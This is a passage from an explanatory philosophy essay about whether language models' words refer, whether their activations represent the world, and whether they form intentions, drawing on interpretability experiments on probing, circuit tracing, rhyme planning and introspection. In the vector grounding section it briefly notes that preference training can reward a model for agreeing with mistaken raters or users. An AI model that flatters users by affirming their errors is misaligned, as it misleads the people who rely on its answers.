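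Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, give that person a made-up name and state true facts about them, without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, played a critical part in the Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But nobody had ever used it for him, so the model can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

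Lederman and Mahowald find a second example more powerful. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Even the named parts didn't exist before the model produced them. Lederman and Mahowald don't report a trial of this task, but they think it is well within the abilities of GPT-4, which could already draw pictures in code and manipulate their parts.

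On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a certain thing. If models have intentions, GPT-4 could simply have intended to use "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can accept that models have intentions, as long as attributing beliefs and intentions to them gives predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to work out. For example, if someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. One could in principle explain this from the model's weights, but it is far easier to say that the model believes Lu is a professor.

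Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions in this undemanding sense, which doesn't require consciousness. The intention is an everyday one, and using a name for Robespierre doesn't involve wanting a reader to recognise anything.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether there are other explanations. One could deny that the new names refer at all, a view Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for. Others, including the philosopher Gary Ostertag in *Meaning by courtesy* (2023), deny that any of a model's text is meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a text's appearing meaningful is some evidence that it is, though the words in the sand show that this evidence is not conclusive.

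Stone and Stojnić's account, which doesn't appeal to intentions, suggests another explanation, based on English conventions for introducing names. After the sentence "Call the left-hand tower Bob", a text can use "Bob" for that tower. The usual meaning of "left-hand tower", together with the picture, determines what "Bob" refers to. Koch also finds it plausible that a model could introduce a name by giving a description. A defender of the standard theory will say that only an agent can *stipulate* what a thing is called. But if a model's other sentences can have their conventional meaning without an intention, it is hard to see why a sentence that introduces a name couldn't.

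The explanation works well for the picture and less well for Marion Starlight. Much of GPT-4's description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something other than the description must determine that reference. An internal state connected with the name "Robespierre" may have produced the text. But perhaps the model hadn't settled on anyone. If a user reran the conversation from that point several times, asking who Marion Starlight was, and the model sometimes answered "Robespierre" and sometimes "Saint-Just", it would be doubtful that the name had referred to either.

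So what the example shows about reference depends first on whether GPT-4 had picked Robespierre beforehand. If it had, it was in a state that functioned at least partly as an intention. Otherwise, there may have been no successful reference to explain.

### The same model in a different community

Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose sentences look like English but mean something else, so those sentences could train a model identical to one trained on English. This case also tests theories of reference. Grindrod makes the related point that a model could learn equally well to predict an artificial language whose words stand for nothing. It seems that nothing inside a model determines what its words refer to.

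*Externalists* about reference accept this because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the person or machine using it. Putnam made the view famous with an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", and their word refers to it and not to H₂O, even when the speaker's inner states match those of a person on Earth.

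Suppose Twin Earth has its own Peano, who did there what Peano did here, and people on both planets have written the same articles. Models trained on the two sets of articles would be identical, and both would write "Peano was born in 1858." An externalist will say that our model's sentence is about our Peano and the Twin Earth model's sentence is about theirs. The words of two students, one on each planet, who had read the same articles would differ in reference in the same way. If the objection showed that the models' words don't refer, it would also show that the students' words don't.

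The externalist's answer also covers a model moved from Earth to Twin Earth. Its sentences about Peano will still be about the man named in its training text, and readers there will misunderstand them, as they would misunderstand one of our encyclopedias. But if people on Twin Earth train the model further on their own text, the case becomes more like "Madagascar", and their Peano may eventually become the dominant source.

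A model trained on equal amounts of text from both planets is a harder case. Its uses of "Peano" would have two histories, and neither man would be the dominant source. If someone on Earth asked it a question, the question might determine which man its answer referred to. Otherwise there might be no fact of the matter. A person who had read books from both planets without noticing the difference would be in the same position, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

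Externalism limits what we can learn about a model's mind from what its words refer to. The models on the two planets are the same inside, yet their words refer to different men. So the fact that a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano doesn't show that the model has any thought about him, or any internal state that represents him.

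## Are any of a model's internal states about the world?

Whether anything inside a model represents Peano, or anything else in the world, is a question about the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each text it processes. (The weights, by contrast, stay the same once training is over.)

### Three conditions for representation

Engineers tend to use "representation" for any pattern of activation that correlates with something. Millière and Buckner set a stricter standard, based on what most naturalistic theories of representation have in common. To count as a representation, a state must reliably carry information about what it represents. The system must use that information, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong.

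The first condition has a mathematical form. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that a state $R$ carries about a feature $z$ as

$$I(R, z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$$

Here $H(R)$, the *entropy* of $R$, measures how widely the probabilities spread over $R$'s possible values, and $H(R \mid z)$ measures how widely they still spread once one knows $z$. If $R$ and $z$ are independent, the result is zero. Carrying information is an easy condition to meet, because almost everything carries information about something else. A map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but people don't use that information to find their way, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

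The possibility of error is harder to explain. Suppose flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "fly or bee" and would never be wrong. Most naturalistic theories avoid this by appealing to the state's function, which is what evolution or learning selected it for. For example, natural selection kept some neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. Certain optical illusions make these neurons respond where there is no edge, and this counts as an error because it isn't what selection kept them for.

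Yetman does not require a history of selection, only that the information enable the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature. But Yetman also leaves open whether a language model's states represent the world or merely features of text.

### A test on grammatical number

Millière and Buckner show how to test for representation using a simple feature, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. So it has to keep track of the fact that "keys" is plural.

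Researchers first train a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones using only the network's activations. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about number. But the model might not use this information to produce its output. Researchers therefore intervene by erasing the information about number, leaving the rest of the activations as intact as they can, and check whether the model starts getting its verbs wrong. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that it does.

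The last step is to examine a mistake. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. It might have recorded the subject as singular and made the error later, or it might have recorded the subject as plural. If the probe reads "plural", researchers can push the activations towards "singular" and run the model again. If the verb is now singular, the wrong record probably caused the mistake.

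These tests can't show that the state is *supposed* to register the subject's number. If it isn't, then "plural" for a singular subject is just an unusual cause of a plural verb, not an error. We need a theory of function to establish what the state is supposed to do. Such a theory is easy to apply to grammatical number, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the right verb, and tracking the subject's number helps it do so.

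Grammatical number is a feature of the text that a model receives, but facts about the world outside language, such as the location of Paris, are not. A text-only model gets its information about Paris from what people wrote, and pretraining rewards it for predicting that text, not for being right about Paris. Suppose that nearly everyone who mentions a certain lighthouse puts it on the wrong island, and that a model has an internal record that matches what they write. One could describe this as a false record of where the lighthouse is or as an accurate record of what people write about it.

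### Boards, places and dates

The best-known experiment on this question used the board game Othello. In 2023 Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a network of the same type as a language model, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to memorise, but it learned to give high probability to legal moves. Using probes on its activations, the researchers could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7% (recounted in Goldstein and Levinstein, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, 2026).

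The probe might have learned to work out the board from activations that recorded only the moves. To test this, the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a piece. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could have led to that board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network records each piece as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

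Later work suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board using many local rules, which sometimes conflict, rather than a single, consistent procedure. There is also no evidence that it uses its record of the board to play out future moves. This counts against saying that it has a coherent model of the game, but not against saying that it represents individual squares.

The experiment is also limited as evidence that a model's internal states are about the world. In Othello, the moves and the rules together determine where every piece is, so a record of the board is in a sense a summary of the text. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Texts about a lighthouse, by contrast, don't determine where the lighthouse is.

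Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave the names of real places and events to Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, and trained linear probes to read coordinates and dates from the activations. In the largest model, the probes' estimates from the fiftieth layer closely matched real geography and chronology, even for names the probes hadn't been trained on. Some individual neurons also tracked location or time. These results show that the model carries information about where places are, but not how the model uses it. They also don't settle whether the internal state is about the place or about what people write, because people usually write the truth about where cities are.

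In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku with *circuit tracing*, a method that maps the intermediate steps between a prompt and the output. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It activated *features*, or patterns in its activations, connected with Texas, and then answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California instead, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used a record of the state, which the prompt hadn't named. They also found that many of the same features are active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, so these features, at least, are not about particular words. Separate parts of the network handle the final step into a particular language.

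Newer tools let researchers study a model's activations without deciding in advance what to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* split activations into thousands of features without labelled examples. Researchers used them to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet for specific people and places, and these features respond to images as well as text. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about those activations in ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods partly answer the worry that a probe finds information the model doesn't use. But researchers still have to intervene on a feature to find out what it does.

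Researchers have had more trouble finding a model's record of whether a statement is *true*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that others had trained to separate true statements from false ones, and found that the probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. The probes had probably detected something that only correlates with truth, such as being a simple affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. An internal state can therefore represent Texas without being a belief about Texas.

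### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

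Language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers), and training puts the vectors of words with similar uses close together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this arrangement alone doesn't solve Harnad's problem, since a vector that relates only to other vectors is no more connected to the world than a symbol that relates only to other symbols. They ask how a model's vectors could be about things in the world regardless of how anyone interprets them.

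"Grounding" can mean a link to perception and movement, to other words, to what the speakers in a conversation share, or to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière think only a fifth kind, *referential grounding*, bears on the vector grounding problem. It connects a representation to the thing it represents, while the other four mostly connect representations to one another or presuppose that they already have content. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding bears on the problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

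Their solution requires that a state carry information about the thing and that training selected the state because it carries that information. They think text-only models easily meet the first requirement, because the world affects what people write. The link is indirect, but people can also think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

The second requirement is harder to meet. A base model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it succeeds by matching text, so the philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that predicting text could give a model's states the function of representing the world.

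Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that developers train models further after pretraining. Suppose judges compare pairs of replies and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. In the lighthouse case, judges who checked a chart would mark down the usual answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make the preferred replies more likely. Whether a reply succeeds now depends on facts about the world, so training favours internal states that carry information about the world. These states have the function of tracking the world even if the model still makes mistakes, because a mistake is a failure to perform that function.

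This example depends on the raters knowing the facts, and real raters often don't. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that non-experts often prefer a convincing reply that supports a mistaken user. If the raters are also wrong about which island the lighthouse is on, training rewards the model for agreeing with them, and its states may acquire the function of tracking what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to areas where preference training has emphasised accuracy. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks gives them a better example, because when a computer runs the model's program and checks the result, success doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the program.

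They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining could be enough in some areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so it is more efficient to keep track of the situation than to memorise the descriptions. If that is right, Butlin's doubt is weaker, because tracking the world could be how a model predicts text. Similarly, pumping blood is a heart's function because that is how the heart helps an animal survive.

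Experiments outside ordinary text support the claim that training on prediction tends to make networks track hidden causes. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences produced by a process whose states were not in the training data. The networks' activations encoded the probability of each hidden state, even when these probabilities formed a complicated fractal pattern. Piantadosi and Hill cite AlphaFold, which was trained to predict the shapes of single proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges parts of a protein correctly around the place where one would be.

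But when texts contain an error, pretraining rewards a model for repeating it. So it's unclear whether pretraining selects states for tracking places or for tracking what people write about places. Similar uncertainty arises with animals. A toad snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Philosophers disagree about whether the state that makes it snap represents a fly or just a small, dark, moving thing, but few conclude that it represents nothing. The lighthouse case likewise leaves open *what* a base model represents, and isn't a reason to think it represents nothing.

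Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. It would write the same text, but they hold that none of its states would represent anything, because nothing selected them. Even brief training would begin to change this. If representation depends on selection in this way, examining a model's weights and activations can't show that it represents the world unless one also knows how it got them. Someone who finds this implausible could prefer conditions like Yetman's, which the untrained model could meet.

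### Images, robots and tools

If the problem with text-only models is that they never encounter the world, giving them visual input seems a natural solution. Many current models process images as well as text and turn both into vectors in the same space. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that an argument from lack of perception wouldn't apply to these models, even if it worked against text-only ones.

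Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model can represent the world without images or a body, and that having them doesn't guarantee that it will. A network that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels, and whether it represents dogs depends on what training selected its states for. Similarly, if engineers attach a language model to a robot and use it to translate spoken commands into instructions for a separate controller, the robot's movements alone don't change what the model's states are about.

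Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post on the Brains Blog describes newer systems in which the connection is closer. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models learn from images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its movements. Training keeps some internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. This makes the lighthouse problem less serious, since a robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place will miss it regardless of what people have written about cups.

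A text-only model can't have learned today's temperature in Oslo from its training data, but it can look it up with a tool, and its activations will then depend on a recent measurement. Whether the model represents the temperature still depends on whether it uses this information and on what training selected it to do. Tools also make it less clear which system has the representation. If a program stores the temperature in a file for the model to read later, the file might be part of a larger system that represents the temperature, or just a note that the model consults. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave this open. They also suggest that if models represent the world, they may divide it up in ways that don't match human concepts.

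### Does "bat" have only one vector?

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a chatbot's sentence about a bat has no meaning. Their argument rests partly on the claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. If so, nothing would settle which kind of bat the word was about, even if this vector caused the model to write it.

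A model starts with a vector for each token, called an *initial embedding*, which is the same wherever the token occurs. This vector then passes through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* adds information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The result is a *contextual embedding*, which differs from one text to another. For example, the vector for "bat" is different after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket.

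These differences can correspond to differences in meaning. In 2019 Coenen and colleagues at Google examined how an earlier language model, BERT, encoded the word "die" in many sentences. The vectors for "die" formed separate groups for the English verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article. BERT could use the words on both sides of a word to encode it, whereas the models behind most chatbots use only the words before it. If one of these models reads "The bat flew out of the cave", its vector at "bat" can't reflect the cave, but its vectors from "cave" onward can combine information about both.

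Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about names. They argue that a model has a single vector for all the millions of people called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali were the main source of that vector, the name would refer to him even when a chatbot was telling another Muhammad his credit score. But the model's contextual embedding of the name can differ between a message about a customer's finances and one about the boxer.

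They also say that a model has no memories of Jackson Heights or New York University to consult when someone asks how to get from one to the other. The experiments on places and on state capitals are evidence against this as a general claim. Their further point that a model chooses its words partly at random doesn't support their view either, because the random choice comes after the network has computed its probabilities and so shows nothing about what the activations represent.

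The rest of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument applies however many vectors a word has. Two vectors for "bat" would show that a model separates two patterns of use, but not that one vector is about animals and the other about sports equipment. They note that the same kind of network can process text, protein sequences or recordings of brain activity, and that its computations don't show which. They argue that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. This is a good objection to inferring what vectors represent from the vectors alone. But a theory of representation based on causes and selection also considers how the vectors were produced, and a network trained on proteins has a different history from one trained on English.

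### Can relations between concepts supply meaning?

Piantadosi and Hill apply conceptual role theory to language models. According to this theory, what a concept means depends on how it relates to other concepts, above all in reasoning. Their example is a postage stamp. One can imagine stamps that are made of glass, or bigger than a house, or chemical traces left by intelligent ants. In every case, somebody pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" also mean something, although nobody can point to what they stand for. Piantadosi and Hill therefore treat reference as just one part of a concept's role, and one that some concepts lack.

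Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains a lot of information about how concepts are related, because people used those concepts when they wrote it. If they are right, a text-only model could have meaningful states without contact with the world.

Patel and Pavlick tested this with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. They gave it the names of reddish colours with numbers for how much red, green and blue each contained, and it could then predict the numbers for blues. They also showed it grids of zeros with a single 1 and told it in which direction the 1 lay. After examples with only northerly or easterly directions, it could answer questions about south and west. So the model already had the relations between these concepts, and a few examples were enough to connect them to the colour numbers and the grids.

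But those examples matter because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, different sets of things can be related in the same way, and then the relations alone don't determine which set a system represents.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply this objection to the word "and", which ought to be an easy case for conceptual role theory. On this theory, "and" means what it does because people infer "A and B" from A together with B, and infer each of A and B from "A and B". An AND-gate, a simple electronic component, has the same structure, since its output is high only if both inputs are high. But it could be part of an electrical panel that represents nothing. An engineer who took low voltage to stand for "true" could use the same component to compute "or". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses conjunction only if what it connects can be true or false, and they deny that this is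 so for a model's output.

The first half of this argument shows that structure isn't enough, but the second half depends on their other arguments that a model's sentences have no content. If training has given some of the model's states the function of tracking the world, those states can be right or wrong, and the model's "and" may connect contents. Conceptual role could then help determine what a model's more abstract states mean without supplying all their content.

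Ned Block, a philosopher who helped develop the theory, questioned whether a conceptual role *is* a content or merely helps determine one, as Millière and Buckner report. If everything a person believes about stamps is part of the role, then changing any of those beliefs could change the concept, and no two people would mean quite the same thing by "stamp". It is also hard to see how relations between symbols could make a sentence true or false. Block's version of the theory included how concepts connect perception with action, and a text-only model doesn't perceive or act in any ordinary sense. Even if a model's activations have the right statistical relations to one another, the model may be imitating patterns of reasoning without being bound by them, whereas a reasoner who finds a contradiction has to give up a belief.

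### The Chinese room and derived intentionality

The best-known argument that computation can't produce intentionality is Searle's *Chinese room*, from 1980. Searle imagined himself in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes back answers that seem to come from someone who knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing he lacks, so Searle concluded that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

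A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that he would then be running a second system that understands what he doesn't. Another reply is that the room might understand Chinese if it were inside a robot with cameras. Searle objected that the cameras would just send him more symbols.

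The Chinese room argument is mainly about understanding, which demands more than representation does. Neurons that detect edges understand nothing, but they carry information about edges and can misrepresent them. Similarly, if Searle kept notes in the room that tracked something in the world and guided his answers, the notes could be about that thing even though he doesn't know Chinese. So Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything.

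Keshet applies Searle's and Harnad's arguments to current models and concludes that the models have only derived intentionality. Keshet argues that the training objective captures statistical regularities in language, not truth, and that text-only models work in a closed domain where each token relates only to other tokens. Models that also process images often neglect the images and rely on the text, which Keshet takes as a sign that their outputs still lack real grounding.

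These premises are open to dispute. Keshet's description of training fits pretraining better than post-training, in which developers also reward accuracy and working programs. The domain isn't closed, because what people write depends on what happens in the world. And a model that ignores an image and describes something that isn't there may be misrepresenting the scene, which it can do only if it can represent the scene.

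Keshet also replies to *functionalism*, the view that mental states depend on their causal roles and not on what a system is made of. Keshet says that producing the same outputs for the same inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists care about the causes and effects of internal states, which can differ between two systems with the same inputs and outputs. This is why researchers intervene on activations instead of just reading what a model writes.

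A state can be about something without anyone interpreting it, even if people shaped how the state came about. People have bred dogs for centuries to find birds by scent, but a dog's perception of a bird is still about the bird when nobody is there to interpret it. The same could be true of a language model, although people wrote its training data and decide what counts as success. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak noted that engineers also tune the controller of a heating system until it works well, and asked what makes a language model different. By the same standard as the dog, a well-tuned controller may have a very simple state that is about temperature, in which case it differs from a language model in degree.

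Keshet's strongest argument is that original intentionality requires a state to mean something *to* the system that has it. Probes and interventions can show that a record of Texas affects a model's answer, but not that it means anything to the model. Experiments on the neurons that detect edges have the same limitation. If Keshet's requirement is right, the evidence doesn't settle whether language models' states have original intentionality. If original intentionality requires only information, use and the possibility of error, then some models' states very probably have it, though it may often be unclear exactly what they are about.

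## Do models have intentions in the everyday sense?

To have an intention in the everyday sense is to aim at something or be settled on doing it. Even if some of a model's internal states are about the world, they may not be intentions. For example, a model can use an internal representation of Texas to answer a question without aiming at anything. Some researchers look for states inside a model that work as intentions do, while others look at whether a model behaves as something with an aim would.

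### Five properties of intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams takes the first approach in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which draws five properties from philosophers' work on intention:

- *Directive function.* An intention has the job of making the world fit it, like the list of Anscombe's shopper.
- *Distality.* An intention can concern the near or distant future. People intend to snap their fingers now, and they intend to retire in thirty years.
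- *Abstraction.* An intention can be more or less detailed. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job has left almost everything open.
- *Commitment.* An intention settles on one of several conflicting options, and people don't normally drop it without a reason.
- *Planning.* An intention leads to further intentions about how to carry it out, and rules out others that conflict with it.

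The ideas of commitment and planning in this list come mainly from Bratman. Williams doesn't treat the list as a definition. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#26 Iwan Williams*), he suggests that the question "Do language models have intentions?" may have no simple answer, because a state could have only some of these properties, or have them only to a degree.

Williams checks two kinds of internal state against the list. One is the *function vector*, which Todd and colleagues identified in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). They studied how models pick up a task from examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", a model will continue with "down". They isolated a pattern of activations that carries the task of giving opposites. When they added this pattern to a model's activations as it processed the word "common" without any examples, the model wrote "rare".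 Other function vectors make a model translate into Spanish or name a country's capital.

A function vector clearly causes behaviour, but Williams also asks whether causing it is the vector's function. During pretraining, a model's predictions resemble the detective's list in Anscombe's example of the shopper, because the training algorithm corrects any prediction that doesn't match the text. When the finished model writes, its predictions work more like the shopper's list, because they determine which words appear. A base model's function vectors may therefore guide its writing only as a side effect of having helped it to predict. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a model for text the model has produced, so it can select internal states for what they make the model write. Williams adds that a function vector may already be active while a model is still reading a long prompt. At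 that stage, the vector may describe the task rather than direct the model to do it.

Function vectors are fairly abstract. The one for opposites specifies a kind of task but not the word it applies to, and Todd and colleagues could to some extent add vectors together to trigger more complex tasks. But Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that a concept's vectors from open-ended questions point in almost unrelated directions to its vectors from multiple-choice questions. What looks like a general instruction to give the opposite may therefore be several narrower ones. They also found other vectors that represent a concept more consistently.

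The other kind of state is an *output feature*, which makes the model more likely to write a particular word. The best evidence about output features comes from poems.

### Planning a rhyme

In March 2025 the Anthropic researchers who had traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features also studied how the model completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the comparison.

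When the researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also planted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the planted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, planting "green" led the model to build a different line, "Upon the meadow's verdant green". But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan.

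Other teams have since looked for planning in open models, whose weights anyone can inspect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. At the end of the first line they added a *steering vector*, the difference between a model's average activations for two rhyme sounds. This changed the rhyme and often the words leading up to it. Steered towards rhymes with "night", one model replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also took second lines from unsteered poems, removed the last word and asked the model to complete each line without seeing the first line of the poem. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the lines had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

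Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. They count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to write the planned word and, before that, something that prepares for the word. Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with up to 14 billion weights, met this standard on a simple task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to anticipate "accountant" and so write "an" rather than "a". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

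Couplets were harder for the Qwen-3 models. By steering the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen could switch the rhyme about 40% of the time, so these models represented a rhyme in advance. But the new wording before the rhyme didn't help a model reach it, since a model steered towards the new rhyme was just as likely to produce it after the original wording.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where the information about the rhyme is when a model uses it. They tested models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B often changed its rhyme, doing so 63% of the time at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The other models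 relied throughout on the word at the end of the first line.

A model that looks back at "fright" whenever it needs a rhyme may not have planned anything, just as a walker who reads the signpost at every junction can reach the right village without having planned a route. So a probe that finds the rhyme at the line break is poor evidence of planning. Evidence from changing a model's activations is better but mixed. Some models choose a word in advance and write towards it, at least some of the time. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, larger models did this more often, though the models tested were much smaller than the best commercial ones.

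The rhyme study supports four of Williams's five properties to some degree. The "rabbit" features direct what the model writes, and they constrain the words before the rhyme as a means of reaching it. They also act at a distance, though a short one, since the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break. The plan can also be abstract, in that it can concern a sound as well as a particular word.

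Williams thinks commitment is the weakest point. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both influenced the line. Because a model picks each token partly at random, it might write "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and something else in the other three. Williams concludes that the features *bias* the model towards an ending but don't commit it to one.

But people's minds also activate competing words. In the psychologists' account of speech that Stojnić uses, a speaker who is about to say "dog" also has "cat" weakly active, which doesn't mean the speaker isn't going to say "dog". Chance doesn't rule out commitment either, since someone can toss a coin to choose a restaurant and then stick to the result. It would count against commitment if nothing settled the ending before the last word. In the poem, "like a starving" practically rules out "habit", so the model may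 settle on its ending as it writes the line, partly because of the words it has already written.

### Which words does a model accept as its own?

People can usually tell whether they meant to say something or it slipped out. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can do something similar. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident.

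The model could have reached this verdict by rereading the sentence and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by consulting what it had been about to say. To test which, Lindsey added a vector representing bread to the model's activations while it was processing the sentence, before the forced answer. The vector was the model's activations when asked about bread minus its average activations for other words. The model then often accepted "bread" as intentional. It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

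Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word. Planting the matching concept significantly reduced how often the model disowned the word, but only in layers just past the middle of the network. Planting a different concept didn't reduce it as much, so disturbance alone didn't explain the effect. Planting the matching concept only after the forced answer didn't reduce it. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the planted concept hadn't simply overwritten what it read. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other models showed it more weakly.

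So these models judge a word by a trace of their own earlier processing as well as by how it fits the text. It is less clear whether that trace is an intention. Lindsey uses "intention" for the model's earlier prediction of its output, and suggests that the model checks how likely the word was given its earlier activations. This sounds more like checking a forecast than remembering a decision. But when a model is writing, its prediction also produces the word, so forecast and decision are harder to separate than in a person. The experiment shows that a model can track which words came from its own processing, but not that it had settled on any of them.

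Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that models are unreliable at noticing their own states. Lindsey told the models that someone might plant a thought in their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the commercial models claimed to have noticed anything. Base models did no better than chance.

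Other researchers have replicated this detection result in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, given a helpful prompt, detected 39.9% of planted concepts, with 0.8% false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found evidence of detection, but it depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They argue that models detect that something is unusual but do not reliably identify what it is, and often guess a common word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the detection is accurate but asks whether a model represents its own state or merely reacts to an irregularity and reports it.

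These criticisms apply less directly to the forced words. If the model had only detected that something was odd, planting an unrelated concept should have worked as well as planting the right one. So the content of the earlier state mattered in that case, even if the model had no higher-level awareness of it.

### A definition based on reasons for acting

In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede argue that matching internal states to a list of properties is too fragile a method for finding intentions, and that such research also needs evidence from behaviour. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues offer a definition that can be applied using behaviour alone. It covers the intention *with which* an agent acts, not the kind of intention for the future that Bratman attributes to planning agents.

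On their account, an agent intends an outcome if bringing it about is the agent's reason for acting. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will do so, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

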